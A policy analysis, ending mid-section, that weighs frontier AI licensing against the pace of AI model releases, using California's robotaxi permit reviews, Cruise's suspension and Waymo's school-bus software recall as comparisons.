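# Licensing timelines and the pace of frontier AI releases

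## Licenses, release cycles and the gap between them

Frontier AI licensing is the proposal that a company should need official permission before it releases, or in stricter versions before it trains, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. These include the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Licensing proposals borrow from fields where governments already decide what may reach the public, above all new drugs and, more recently, driverless taxis, whose operators spent years moving through California's permit stages. The obvious objection is that AI developers release something new every few weeks, so a permit that takes years looks useless for a product that may be off the market in months. The strength of this objection depends on what a license would cover and how long a review would take, and discussions of the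 subject often leave both vague.

### What a license is

A license, or permit, is official permission without which an activity is unlawful. Every license creates a gate, a point that a product may not pass until someone with the power to refuse approves it.

Other forms of regulation lack this power to refuse. Registration requires a developer to tell the government who it is and what it is building. Disclosure requires it to publish or hand over certain information. In an audit, an outsider checks the company's practices or claims, and under liability rules the company pays if its product does harm. These measures can change how a company behaves, sometimes a great deal, but a developer could register, disclose alarming test results, receive a damning audit and still release its model the same day. Under Executive Order 14110, a US order issued in 2023 and since revoked, developers of certain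 powerful models had to report test results to the government but did not have to wait for an answer.

Most proposals for licensing frontier models describe a system like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies to new medicines, which *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls approval regulation. This is more specific than licensing, since some licenses, such as fishing licenses, require no test. Under approval regulation, a firm must first test its product, and the regulator uses the resulting data to decide whether the firm may go on to the next step, such as putting the product on sale. The testing requirement and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other. The regulator can dictate how a firm runs its trials because the firm needs the results to win approval. The firm also tests more than it otherwise would, because the regulator's bar is usually higher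 than its own.

Carpenter and Ezell also observe that the main cost of such a system lies in the experiments that come before the agency's decision, much more than in the decision itself. Arguments about speed therefore need to separate review time from elapsed time. Review time runs from a complete application to the regulator's answer. Elapsed time runs from a first permit to full commercial permission, and includes any testing and engineering the company does in between. The same elapsed time can result from a slow industry with a prompt regulator or a fast industry with a slow one.

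Licensing of AI models entered serious policy debate in 2023. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements to show governments what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. The paper's many contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. To enforce compliance, they suggested that a government could either give a supervisory authority the power to find and punish violations, or license the deployment of frontier models and potentially their development too. They argued for acting before release because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in a new model, a model in wide use is hard to control, and its capabilities can spread quickly. They also warned against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly relative to AI progress.

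### What a developer releases

Approval regulation needs a definite thing to approve. In drug regulation that thing is the molecule, which stays the same after approval. Carpenter and Ezell put an identifiable unit first among the conditions that make the FDA's system workable, and they doubt that frontier AI meets this condition. Developers' own release notes give good reason for this doubt, because a company may ship several quite different kinds of change under one product name.

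The largest change is a newly trained model, with new weights (the billions of numbers, set in training, that determine what a model does). A developer can also train an existing model further. Outsiders often cannot tell which of the two has happened, because the version number is a marketing decision. Some of these changes come with no new version number. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the name "chat-latest" points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI replaced the model behind that name in June, August and October 2026.

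Developers can change a model's safeguards without changing the model itself. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and as Claude Mythos 5.2, which is open only to vetted organizations. Google has also released a version of Gemini 4 Argon for approved cybersecurity defenders, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Developers can also add tools after release. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 and five weeks later gave it the ability to operate a computer, which arguably changes what the model can do more than a modest round of retraining would. But hardly anyone would want a regulator to review a change like OpenAI's in February, which made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without altering its weights.

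A licensing law would have to specify which of these changes are material, meaning large enough that the existing license no longer covers the product. The count below includes only new named models.

### How often new models appear

The release interval is the time between a developer's consecutive model releases. The table below lists the general-purpose language models that the three developers made publicly available between December 2025 and early December 2026. It leaves out specialist models for coding, images, speech, biology and cybersecurity, Google's smaller open-weight Gemma models, and updates without a new model name. Models released on the same day count as one release. A model first offered to everyone as a preview counts from the date of the preview.

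The Anthropic dates come from the company's *Release notes* (2026) and, for the last two entries, from its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The OpenAI dates up to October come from OpenAI's changelog, and the Gemini dates up to mid-October come from Google (2026). The November dates come from two Releasebot compilations of the companies' notices, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) and *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

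| Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Feb 5: Claude Opus 4.6 | Dec 11, 2025: GPT-5.2 | Dec 17, 2025: Gemini 3 Flash |
| Feb 17: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mar 3: GPT-5.3 Instant | Feb 19: Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Apr 16: Claude Opus 4.7 | Mar 5: GPT-5.4 | Mar 3: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| May 28: Claude Opus 4.8 | Mar 17: GPT-5.4 mini and nano | May 19: Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Jun 9: Claude Fable 5 | Apr 24: GPT-5.5 | Jul 21: Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite |
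| Jun 30: Claude Sonnet 5 | Jul 9: GPT-5.6 family | Aug 13: Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Jul 24: Claude Opus 5 | Sep 3: GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2: Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Sep 1: Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 22: GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Oct 13: Gemini 4 Argon |
| Sep 22: Claude Opus 5.5 | Sep 29: GPT-6.1 Sol | Nov 10: Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Nov 9: Claude Fable 5.2 | Oct 26: GPT-6.1 Terra | Nov 12: Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| | Nov 17: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Nov 18: Gemini 4 Neon |
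| **Median gap: 24 days** | **Median gap: 24.5 days** | **Median gap: 25.5 days** |

The three medians are surprisingly close, at about three and a half weeks each, but they are only approximate. The individual gaps range from two days to 82, and starting Anthropic's count with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 would raise its median to 31.5 days.

A more serious complication is that many of these models are smaller, cheaper relatives of a flagship, which a licensing law aimed at severe risks might ignore. If only each company's most capable generally available model counts, the median gap is 69 days for Anthropic (Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, then Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2) and 75 days for OpenAI (GPT-5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6, 6 and 6.2). Google's top models came too irregularly for a median to mean much, with 236 days between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon and then 28 days before Carbon. The technology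 analyst Evans (2026), in *12 July 2026*, described a similar pace across the industry, with the leading laboratories overtaking one another every month or two.

The claim that five frontier models appeared in about two weeks in July 2026 seems to originate with *Five Frontier Models Shipped in Two Weeks*, from the programming newsletter codingwithroby (2026). It is nearly right, but the period was sixteen days, July 1 to 16, and one of the five models was not new. Claude Fable 5 had first appeared on June 9, and Anthropic was restoring access after a suspension that followed US export controls on the model. The other four were Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI on July 8, GPT-5.6 from OpenAI and Muse Spark 1.1 from Meta on July 9, and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI on July 16. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also reported the three American launches, in AI Safety Newsletter's *New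 Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. Build Fast with AI's *New AI Models July 2026* (2026) counts five launches in nine days, because it leaves out Fable 5 and includes Inkling, a model released on July 15. By either count, at least four new models from four companies came out within nine days. This period was unusually busy, though, and isn't good evidence of how often any one developer releases models.

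### What a review would do to the flow of releases

For simplicity, we assume that the review time, R, and the release interval, T, are constant. The outcome then depends on whether the regulator can review several models at once.

Suppose a license review takes R days and a developer finishes a new model every T days. If the regulator can review several models at once, every model comes out R days later than it would have. After the initial wait, releases resume at the old rate of one every T days, so the license does not reduce their number, but the public always uses a model R/T generations behind the one the developer has just finished. If the regulator reviews only one model at a time, it keeps up as long as R is shorter than T. When R is longer than T, applications arrive faster than the regulator can decide them, and the backlog grows without limit. The nth model then waits R + (n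 − 1)(R − T) days.

The table works this out for T = 60 days, a round figure slightly below the flagship medians for Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Review time | Reviews in parallel: generations behind | One at a time: growth of backlog per year | One at a time: wait for the tenth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.5 | none | 30 days |
| 6 months (180 days) | 3 | about 4 models | about 3.5 years |
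| 3 years (1,095 days) | about 18 | nearly 6 models | about 28.5 years |

A backlog is fundamentally a staffing problem. To prevent one, the regulator needs at least R/T teams working in parallel, which means three teams for a six-month review and a single developer. A real regulator would face every developer at once. The three companies above made 32 releases in 342 days, or one about every eleven days, so if all of those models needed a license, even 30-day reviews would require three teams, and six-month reviews would require seventeen. That is a large agency, especially given how few people have the right expertise, but money could in principle pay for it. Hiring more staff would not reduce the lag of R/T generations unless it also made each review shorter.

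Six months may also be an awkward length for a review because some models are replaced or retired sooner than that. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, 2026, and by December 1 had announced that it would send all requests for Argon to its successor, Carbon, from December 15, nine weeks after Argon's release. OpenAI planned to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary use in ChatGPT five and a half months after launch. If a six-month review had started on either model's release date, permission would have arrived after its developer was ready to drop the model.

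The formula treats T as fixed, but developers choose when to release. A developer that had to pay for a review of each release would presumably skip minor versions and keep approved models on sale for longer. Fewer generations would then pass during each review, though the delay in days would be the same.

### The mismatch argument

The objection from speed can now be stated more exactly. I take the premises in the order in which the conclusion needs them.

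Premise 1: A license would attach to each model, so that every new model would need its own decision.

Premise 2: Developers release new models every few weeks, or roughly every two months if only flagships count.

Premise 3: Reviewing an AI model would take about as long as robotaxi permitting took in California, that is, years.

If review takes many times longer than the time between releases, the public falls many generations behind the newest models, and a regulator without enough staff also builds up a backlog.

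Premise 5: No government would keep such a system going for long. It would start waving applications through, or abolish the requirement.

Conclusion: A license cannot work as a real check on frontier models.

Premise 2 is well supported by the release dates, and Premise 4 is arithmetic. Premise 1 describes only one possible design, since regulators can also license a company or a particular use. Premise 5 is a political forecast, and drug regulation gives some reason to doubt it, because governments around the world have kept slow and expensive approval processes for decades. The comparison is imperfect, since a drug does not usually become obsolete while its application is pending. Premise 5 also treats delay as purely harmful, which some supporters of licensing would dispute.

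Premise 3 is the weakest, and without it the argument loses most of its force. The California figure is total elapsed time, including the years companies spent getting their vehicles to drive safely, whereas R is review time alone. Using that figure for R assumes that the regulator was responsible for the entire wait. The wait was far shorter in a case from AI itself. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on June 26, 2026, at the US government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities, and released it to the public thirteen days later. With T at 60 days, that lag is about a fifth of a generation.

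The GPT-5.6 assessment was voluntary, and thirteen days may have been enough only because the government asked for little, so it does not show that AI review is naturally quick. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug regulators generally know where to look for harm, such as in the liver, and have established statistics for what they find there. Frontier AI has no comparable list of known harms, and a regulator that insisted on one before granting a license could take much longer than two weeks.

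## How long California's robotaxi permits took

Premise 3 of the mismatch argument, that a review takes years, rests on the experience of two companies in California. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, received its first permit to test automated cars on the state's roads in 2014 and could not charge the public for driverless rides until August 2023. Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016, took about seven years, from 2015 to June 2022, to start a small paid service that ran only at night. But for most of both periods, no agency was considering an application from either company to run a paid driverless service.

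### What each permit allows

Two state agencies issue robotaxi permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an automated car may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates charter cars as well as utilities, decides whether a company may carry passengers in one.

The DMV issues three kinds of permit. The first lets a company test its cars with a safety driver on board who can take over. The second lets it test with no driver in the car. The third, a deployment permit, lets it sell its service outside a testing program, and the DMV issued one each to Cruise and Waymo in 2021 (California DMV, 2021). A deployment permit is valid only within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the company designed the car and the state has cleared it.

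The CPUC has four permits, described in its *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. They differ in whether a safety driver is present and whether the company may charge. The CPUC calls free rides a pilot and paid rides deployment. Each permit requires a DMV permit first. A company applying to the CPUC to charge for driverless rides must also submit a passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how riders identify the right car and what the company does if someone outside threatens them.

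The table shows when the two companies obtained each permit. Most of the dates come from the two agencies. The exact day of Waymo's driverless testing permit comes from *California Permits Waymo to Test Driverless Autonomous Cars on Its Streets* (Shoot, 2018), and the day the CPUC announced Cruise's driverless pilot comes from *California Approves A Pilot Program For Driverless Rides* (Jones, 2021).

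| Permit | Agency | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | 2014 | 2015 |
| Free rides with a safety driver | CPUC | by Feb 2022 | Feb 19, 2020 |
| Testing without a driver | DMV | Oct 30, 2018 | Oct 2020 |
| Free driverless rides | CPUC | Nov 18, 2022 | Jun 4, 2021 |
| Commercial deployment | DMV | Sep 30, 2021, with safety drivers; driverless by Dec 2022 | Sep 30, 2021, driverless at night |
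| Paid rides with a safety driver | CPUC | Feb 28, 2022 | Feb 28, 2022 |
| Paid driverless rides | CPUC | Aug 10, 2023 | Jun 2, 2022, at night; Aug 10, 2023, at all hours |

Waymo was two years ahead of Cruise in testing without a driver, but Cruise was first to charge for driverless rides. In 2021 Waymo asked the DMV only for permission to deploy cars with safety drivers, according to Reuters' *GM's Cruise, Alphabet's Waymo Win Permits to Offer Self-Driving Rides* (2021), whereas Cruise applied directly for driverless service and accepted tight limits. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) allowed Cruise to run up to 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., but not in heavy rain or fog.

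The CPUC's 3-1 vote on August 10, 2023, changed less than its publicity suggested. Waymo and Cruise could already carry passengers around San Francisco without a driver at any hour, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). These rides were already running while the CPUC considered the applications, but the companies could not charge for them, except on Cruise's limited night service.

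### How long the reviews took

Filing and decision dates exist for nine applications. The CPUC's dates come from its letters and its public log of applications, *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. Jin and Dave (2021), reporting for Reuters, found the DMV filing dates in state documents.

| Application | Decided by | Filed | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
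| Waymo: deployment with safety drivers | DMV | Jan 19, 2021 | Sep 30, 2021 | 254 |
| Cruise: driverless deployment | DMV | Mar 29, 2021 | Sep 30, 2021 | 185 |
| Cruise: paid rides with a safety driver | CPUC staff | Sep 30, 2021 | Feb 28, 2022 | 151 |
| Cruise: paid driverless rides at night | CPUC vote | Nov 5, 2021 | Jun 2, 2022 | 209 |
| Waymo: paid driverless rides | CPUC vote | Dec 12, 2022 | Aug 10, 2023 | 241 |
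| Cruise: paid driverless rides, whole city, all hours | CPUC vote | Dec 16, 2022 | Aug 10, 2023 | 237 |
| Waymo: Los Angeles and San Francisco Peninsula | CPUC staff | Jan 19, 2024 | Mar 1, 2024 | 42 |
| Waymo: San José and more of the Peninsula | CPUC staff | Mar 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
| Waymo: San Diego, Sacramento and other areas, new vehicle | CPUC staff | Jan 28, 2026 | Aug 14, 2026 | 198 |

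None of these reviews lasted nine months. Some of the figures are a little too high, because review time properly starts with a complete application. Cruise was still answering questions about the request that took 151 days seven weeks after filing it, according to the approval letter, CPUC's *Drivered Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Deployment Program* (2022). Counted from Cruise's last answer, that review took 102 days.

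Waymo's application went through a long review of 241 days. The CPUC spent the first 49 days collecting protests and comments, a period it had extended by four weeks, first for the holidays and then because San Francisco's transport agencies wanted more time. Staff then took 101 days to analyze the application and write a draft approval, which they circulated on May 11, 2023. The CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19144* (2023) is dated June 29, when commissioners first planned to vote, 49 days after the draft went out. The public could comment during the first 20 of those days. The commissioners voted 42 days later than planned. Together, the extension and the postponement account for 70 days, or 29% of the review, although staff could presumably work on the file during at least part of that time.

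The later approvals for Los Angeles and San José were much faster, mainly because they did not need a vote by the commissioners. The commissioners decide a company's first application for paid driverless service, but staff can normally approve an extension if the updated safety plan meets the existing rules. Cruise's request to cover all of San Francisco was also formally a staff decision, but staff used their discretion to send it to the commissioners because it raised policy concerns.

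Protests had little effect on speed. Five public bodies and groups protested the Los Angeles extension, including the city's transportation department, which wanted the state to wait for a bill giving cities more control. CPUC staff found that none of the five had raised a permissible ground and approved the request in 42 days (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002*, 2024). Some opponents appealed to the commissioners, who upheld the approval in June 2024, but Waymo could operate in the meantime. The San José request drew no protests and took 12 days longer than the Los Angeles one (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003*, 2025).

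The most recent extension shows that staff approval is not always quick. San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled Waymo cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. Staff again ruled the protest out of scope. But 93 days after the filing, they asked Waymo how it handles major disruptions and how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars, and they took another 91 days to approve the extension after receiving its answers. The timeline in the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) also shows that Waymo caused some of the delay itself, by applying to the CPUC 68 days after the DMV had approved the larger area. Waymo had hoped to carry its first San Diego riders in mid-2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, so in this case permission probably did hold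 up the launch.

### Where the years went

Waymo's path from its first testing permit to paid driverless service breaks down as follows.

| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to Oct 2018 | about 4 years | Waymo tested with safety drivers; the state had no driverless permit to offer until April 2018 |
| Oct 2018 to Jan 2021 | 812 days | Waymo tested without drivers; the CPUC did not allow fares until Nov 2020 |
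| Jan to Sep 2021 | 254 days | The DMV reviewed Waymo's deployment application |
| Sep 2021 to Dec 2022 | 438 days | Waymo continued testing and obtained further permits from both agencies |
| Dec 2022 to Aug 2023 | 241 days | The CPUC reviewed the application for paid driverless rides |

The two reviews with known dates add up to 495 days, about 15% of the nine years. This is a minimum because it leaves out reviews for which only the approval date is public. The maximum is 1,144 days, or just over three years, if some Waymo application was pending on every one of the 438 days between those two reviews and Waymo applied for its driverless testing permit the day the rules took effect in April 2018. Review therefore took between 15% and 35% of the elapsed time, not counting review of the early permits that required a safety driver.

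The DMV took 185 days and the CPUC 209 to approve Cruise's first paid driverless service. Together, the reviews took 394 days out of roughly seven years, again about 15%. Another 36 days passed between the two reviews, mostly because at least one representative car must operate on California roads for 30 days after the DMV grants its deployment permit.

That month is the only fixed amount of testing on the CPUC's list of requirements, and the companies did far more. Cruise reported over 2 million miles on California roads by June 2021, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Pilot Program to Test Driverless Rides* (2021). Waymo (2018) described its first driverless testing permit as the product of nearly ten years of testing in the state, so it had started well before it needed any permit. The companies drove these miles because their cars were not ready. Cruise had planned to launch a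 commercial service in San Francisco in 2019 but failed to, according to a news report carried by TechYes.

Companies also had to wait for the state to write the rules. California's legislature told the DMV to regulate automated vehicles in 2012, but rules for driverless testing and deployment took effect only in April 2018, and the CPUC did not create a permit for paid rides until November 2020. It is unclear how much this delayed the companies. Waymo had a driverless testing permit within seven months of the 2018 rules, and it applied to the DMV for commercial deployment 60 days after the CPUC created the paid-ride permit, which suggests that it had been close to ready. Cruise took two and a half years to get its driverless testing permit after the rules allowed one, so the rules were not the obstacle, at least at that stage.

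The common claim that regulators took years is therefore only partly right. *CPUC Approves Full Use of Driverless Robocabs in San Francisco*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes "more than five years of implementation and regulatory processes" before the August 2023 vote. The span is accurate, since the CPUC created its pilot programs in May 2018, but it includes the companies' engineering and the writing of the rules as well as the reviews.

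The mismatch argument should use a review time of between a few months and a little over eight months. This helps the case for licensing, but less than its supporters might hope. If a developer finishes a new flagship model every 60 days, a review as long as Waymo's 241 days would still leave the public four generations behind. Two such reviews in sequence, like the DMV's and the CPUC's, would leave it about eight behind. Only a process as quick as the 42-day Los Angeles approval would keep the lag below one generation, and for that approval staff were checking an updated plan from a company whose driverless service the state had already approved.

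### Cruise's crash and suspension

On October 2, 2023, less than eight weeks after the CPUC's vote, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on October 24, mainly on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not at first shown officials the video of the dragging. Cruise disputed this. It later admitted to giving federal investigators a false report about the crash. Under CPUC rules, losing the DMV permit automatically suspends the right to carry paying passengers, and the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists all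 three of Cruise's CPUC permits as suspended. Cruise never resumed driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

One reading is that slow, staged approval does not work. Cruise had tested for eight years, passed every stage and waited 237 days for its last approval, but none of this revealed that its cars might drag an injured person along the road. A longer review of the same kind would hardly have helped.

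But warning signs had appeared during the permit stages. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) summarizes San Francisco's protest against the expansion, in which the city reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars between late May and the end of December 2022, most involving Cruise. Cruise cars had also run over a fire hose and blocked a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency. By August 7, 2023, driverless cars had impeded first responders more than 50 times, according to the request for a rehearing published by SFMTA, the city's transport agency.

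The CPUC called such incidents concerning but approved both companies. *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), its decision on Waymo, acknowledges that the CPUC's rules set no standard of driving performance for applicants to meet. The agency therefore had no standard against which to judge San Francisco's evidence. It checked whether the application was complete and the safety plan reasonable, and left the DMV to judge whether the cars could drive safely. The DMV had relied heavily on manufacturers to certify that they had tested their vehicles and were satisfied that the vehicles were safe.

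A better test might not have prevented the crash. A count of blocked lanes is little help in predicting what a car will do with a person trapped beneath it, and the sequence of events on October 2 was very unusual. But in many of the earlier incidents, cars had also reacted badly to unexpected events, and a regulator with a performance standard could have asked Cruise to explain those incidents before allowing it to expand.

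Cruise's paid driverless service began with 30 cars at night, which was sensibly cautious, but a separate pilot permit let the company run driverless cars all over the city at any hour as long as the rides were free. Free rides are no less dangerous to pedestrians than paid ones, so the stricter limits on paid service restricted Cruise's revenue more than they reduced risk.

There is a better case for permits as a way to reverse a deployment quickly. The DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads 22 days after the crash, without having to win a lawsuit first. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the DMV had already asked the company to halve its active fleet, and Cruise agreed. Both steps were easy to carry out because Cruise controlled all its cars. An AI developer has similar control over a model that runs on its own servers, but not over one whose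 weights it has published.

Even so, officials reversed their approval only after someone had been badly hurt, and they depended on a company with strong reasons not to tell them what had happened. Reversing an approval later is a poor substitute for review before release if the first serious accident could be a catastrophe.

### The rules of April 2026

On April 28, 2026, the California DMV adopted stricter rules that require a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment. Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, which the state had previously excluded (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A company therefore needs at least 100,000 test miles before it can offer driverless commercial service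 with light vehicles, and a million with heavy ones.

The 50,000 miles required in each phase is not much for a robotaxi company of any size. If each car drives 100 miles a day, an assumption that will be wrong for some fleets, 10 cars would take 50 days per phase, or 100 days for both, and 100 cars would take five days per phase, or ten for both. Waymo and Cruise together drove 1.39 million test miles in 2020. At that rate, 50,000 miles takes about 13 days. Trucks must drive 500,000 miles per phase, which would take ten trucks 125 days if each drove 400 miles a day.

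Meeting the mileage requirement is also weak evidence of safety. If a fleet drives 50,000 miles without injuring anyone, its injury rate could still be as high as about one per 17,000 miles, at 95% confidence. The United States has roughly one road death per 80 million miles driven, so no test of this length could show whether a robotaxi is more or less deadly than a human driver. By mid-2021, Cruise had driven about forty times the new minimum.

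The more important change is that applicants must submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. It must address at least 14 areas the DMV has identified. According to lawyers at Covington, on the firm's blog Inside Global Tech, the DMV will evaluate the substance of each safety case and may bring in outside experts. The DMV must be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" before it grants a deployment permit, but the rules don't define that term, which gives officials wide discretion to approve or refuse permits. After industry objections, the DMV also decided that companies need only describe how their evidence supports the case, not submit all of it, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

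This change at the DMV should make it less likely that neither agency evaluates evidence like San Francisco's, although the CPUC's own requirements for robotaxis have not changed. Substantive evaluation may also lengthen the DMV's reviews, but the rules are too new to show by how much. Adopting them took a year from the opening of public comment in April 2025, longer than any of the nine reviews in the table.

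The new rules also let the DMV restrict the size of a company's fleet after approval, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, without suspending the whole permit. In August 2023, the DMV had needed Cruise's agreement to reduce the company's fleet.

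## How permitted robotaxis change their software

Robotaxi software can change quickly because California's permits mainly control where and when the cars drive, while the company decides how they drive. Between January and August 2026, while the CPUC was considering whether Waymo could carry passengers in San Diego and Sacramento, Waymo remotely installed new driving software on all its driverless cars. It did not need California's approval for the update. The usual contrast between slow robotaxis and fast AI models therefore compares two different things, the time a company needs to get permission for a service and the time between versions of a product.

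### What needs permission

The California DMV grants a manufacturer a deployment permit for particular makes and models of car within an operational design domain. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, as adopted in April 2026, requires the DMV's advance approval for seven kinds of change, which are listed in the first row of this table.

| Change | What the company owes the DMV |
|---|---|
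| Level of automation, type of road, geographic area, days or hours, make or model of car, top speed (if raised by more than 15 mph), or removal of a listed restriction such as fog | An amended application, a $3,275 fee and approval before the change |
| Contact details or remote staff | Notice within 10 business days |
| Number of cars | No advance notice; quarterly reports list each car's mileage |
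| Driving software | Nothing, unless it brings about one of the changes in the first row or adds a function missing from the application |
| Discovery of a safety defect | A copy of the federal defect report, on the day the company files it |

A company must tell the DMV if its representative's telephone number changes, and Waymo would need approval to replace its Jaguars with another model. But a company can rewrite or replace the software that decides when to brake without notifying the DMV or getting its approval.

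The DMV has some control over software because it may immediately suspend a company's permit if the company deploys cars with autonomous functions that it did not disclose in its application. But the rules do not define "function", and a new way of predicting other drivers' behavior probably does not count as one.

The rules also require companies to keep updating their software. An applicant must certify that it will make updates available at least once a year or as needed to improve safety, and by the date any new traffic law takes effect. It must also keep its maps current. A permit tied to one version of the software would conflict with these duties, because a car whose software never changed would slowly become illegal or unsafe as roads and laws changed.

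### What the April 2026 rules changed

The rules before the 2026 ones also had a list of changes. Under those earlier rules, reproduced in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, a company testing without a driver had to submit a revised form before making certain listed changes and pay the DMV $70 to process it.

The new rules require much more evidence. A company making one of the seven changes must now submit an updated safety case. For light vehicles, it must also drive at least 25,000 test miles throughout the area and conditions in which it intends to operate, half the distance required for each phase of a first application. Lawyers writing on Inside Global Tech warn companies to allow time for these steps when planning operational or technical changes.

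The DMV also divided applications for testing permits into originals, renewals and modifications. When it adopted the rules, the California DMV explained that companies had found it unclear which requirements applied at which stage. Testing permits last two years, and California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a safety case with every renewal. Deployment permits never expire, so they have only original and amended applications. A company that kept its testing permits would have to describe its current safety case every two years, but a company that held only a deployment permit and never expanded would not have to unless the DMV asked.

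The DMV had proposed going further by requiring companies with testing permits to submit a revised safety case within 10 business days of any material modification to its core elements. This would have given officials regular notice of at least the larger software changes, but no power to hold them back. Companies objected that it was unclear what counted as material and that substantiating every change would be a burden, and the DMV dropped the proposal.

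The objection had some merit, because a small edit to driving software can matter more than a large one. But the DMV could have tried to define the term, or asked for a one-page notice with each release. Instead, it will see a changed safety case only when it requests one or when a company files an application. Test applications must list the software version in each car, but officials can usually find out what a car was running only by asking after an incident.

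### One update, from release to recall

Waymo's best-documented update is a routine release dated August 20, 2025, that caused its cars to drive past stopped school buses. American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo described the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

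Waymo's cars already had a feature meant to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. Afterward, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. The feature had not caused this before the release. The fault came from its interaction with the new predictions, and such faults are hard to find by checking each part separately.

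According to Waymo's published safety reports, the company tests new software in simulation, then on closed courses and public roads, before extending it to the whole fleet. The table shows how the August release and its correction moved through these steps.

| Step | What happened | Who outside Waymo was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Engineers altered the prediction method in the August 20 release | No required notice to California |
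| Testing and approval | Waymo cleared the release internally | No required review by California |
| Rollout | The release was on most cars by mid-September | No required notice to California |
| Monitoring | Waymo recorded the first known event on September 22; engineers traced the cause in October | Police, a television station and a school district saw incidents; NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 |
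| Decision to correct | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved an urgent fix on October 30 | No required approval |
| Correction | Waymo tested the fix and installed it in stages from November 5 to 17 | No required approval |
| Recall | Waymo's Safety Board chose a recall on December 2; Waymo filed it on December 10 | NHTSA and the public received the report |

Waymo found the first known event through its own monitoring, but outsiders noticed the problem at about the same time. In September, WXIA-TV in Atlanta broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to Michigan Public (2025), and NHTSA cited a media report when it opened its investigation. Austin's school district counted 19 violations. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models due to possibly not stopping for school buses* (2025) describes one in which a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still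 in the road. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

NHTSA sent Waymo detailed questions on December 3, with answers due on January 20, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). By December 3, the fix had been on every car for more than two weeks. The federal investigation began 13 days before the committee's decision, so it may have hurried Waymo, but Waymo did not need NHTSA's approval to install the fix.

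The best-known incidents took place in Georgia and Texas, so California's permit rules did not apply to them. But the same release ran on all 3,067 of Waymo's driverless systems, including those in California. It made the cars worse at something they already did. California's rules would not have stopped it, because it did not extend the service area, raise the top speed or add a function.

### How well the corrections worked

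A software recall can usually be done without taking the car to a garage. Waymo owns its cars and can update them remotely, so the recall is mainly a legal record of a defect and its remedy. In May 2025, six months after its November 7, 2024 software release, Waymo filed a recall covering 1,212 systems that had run older software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

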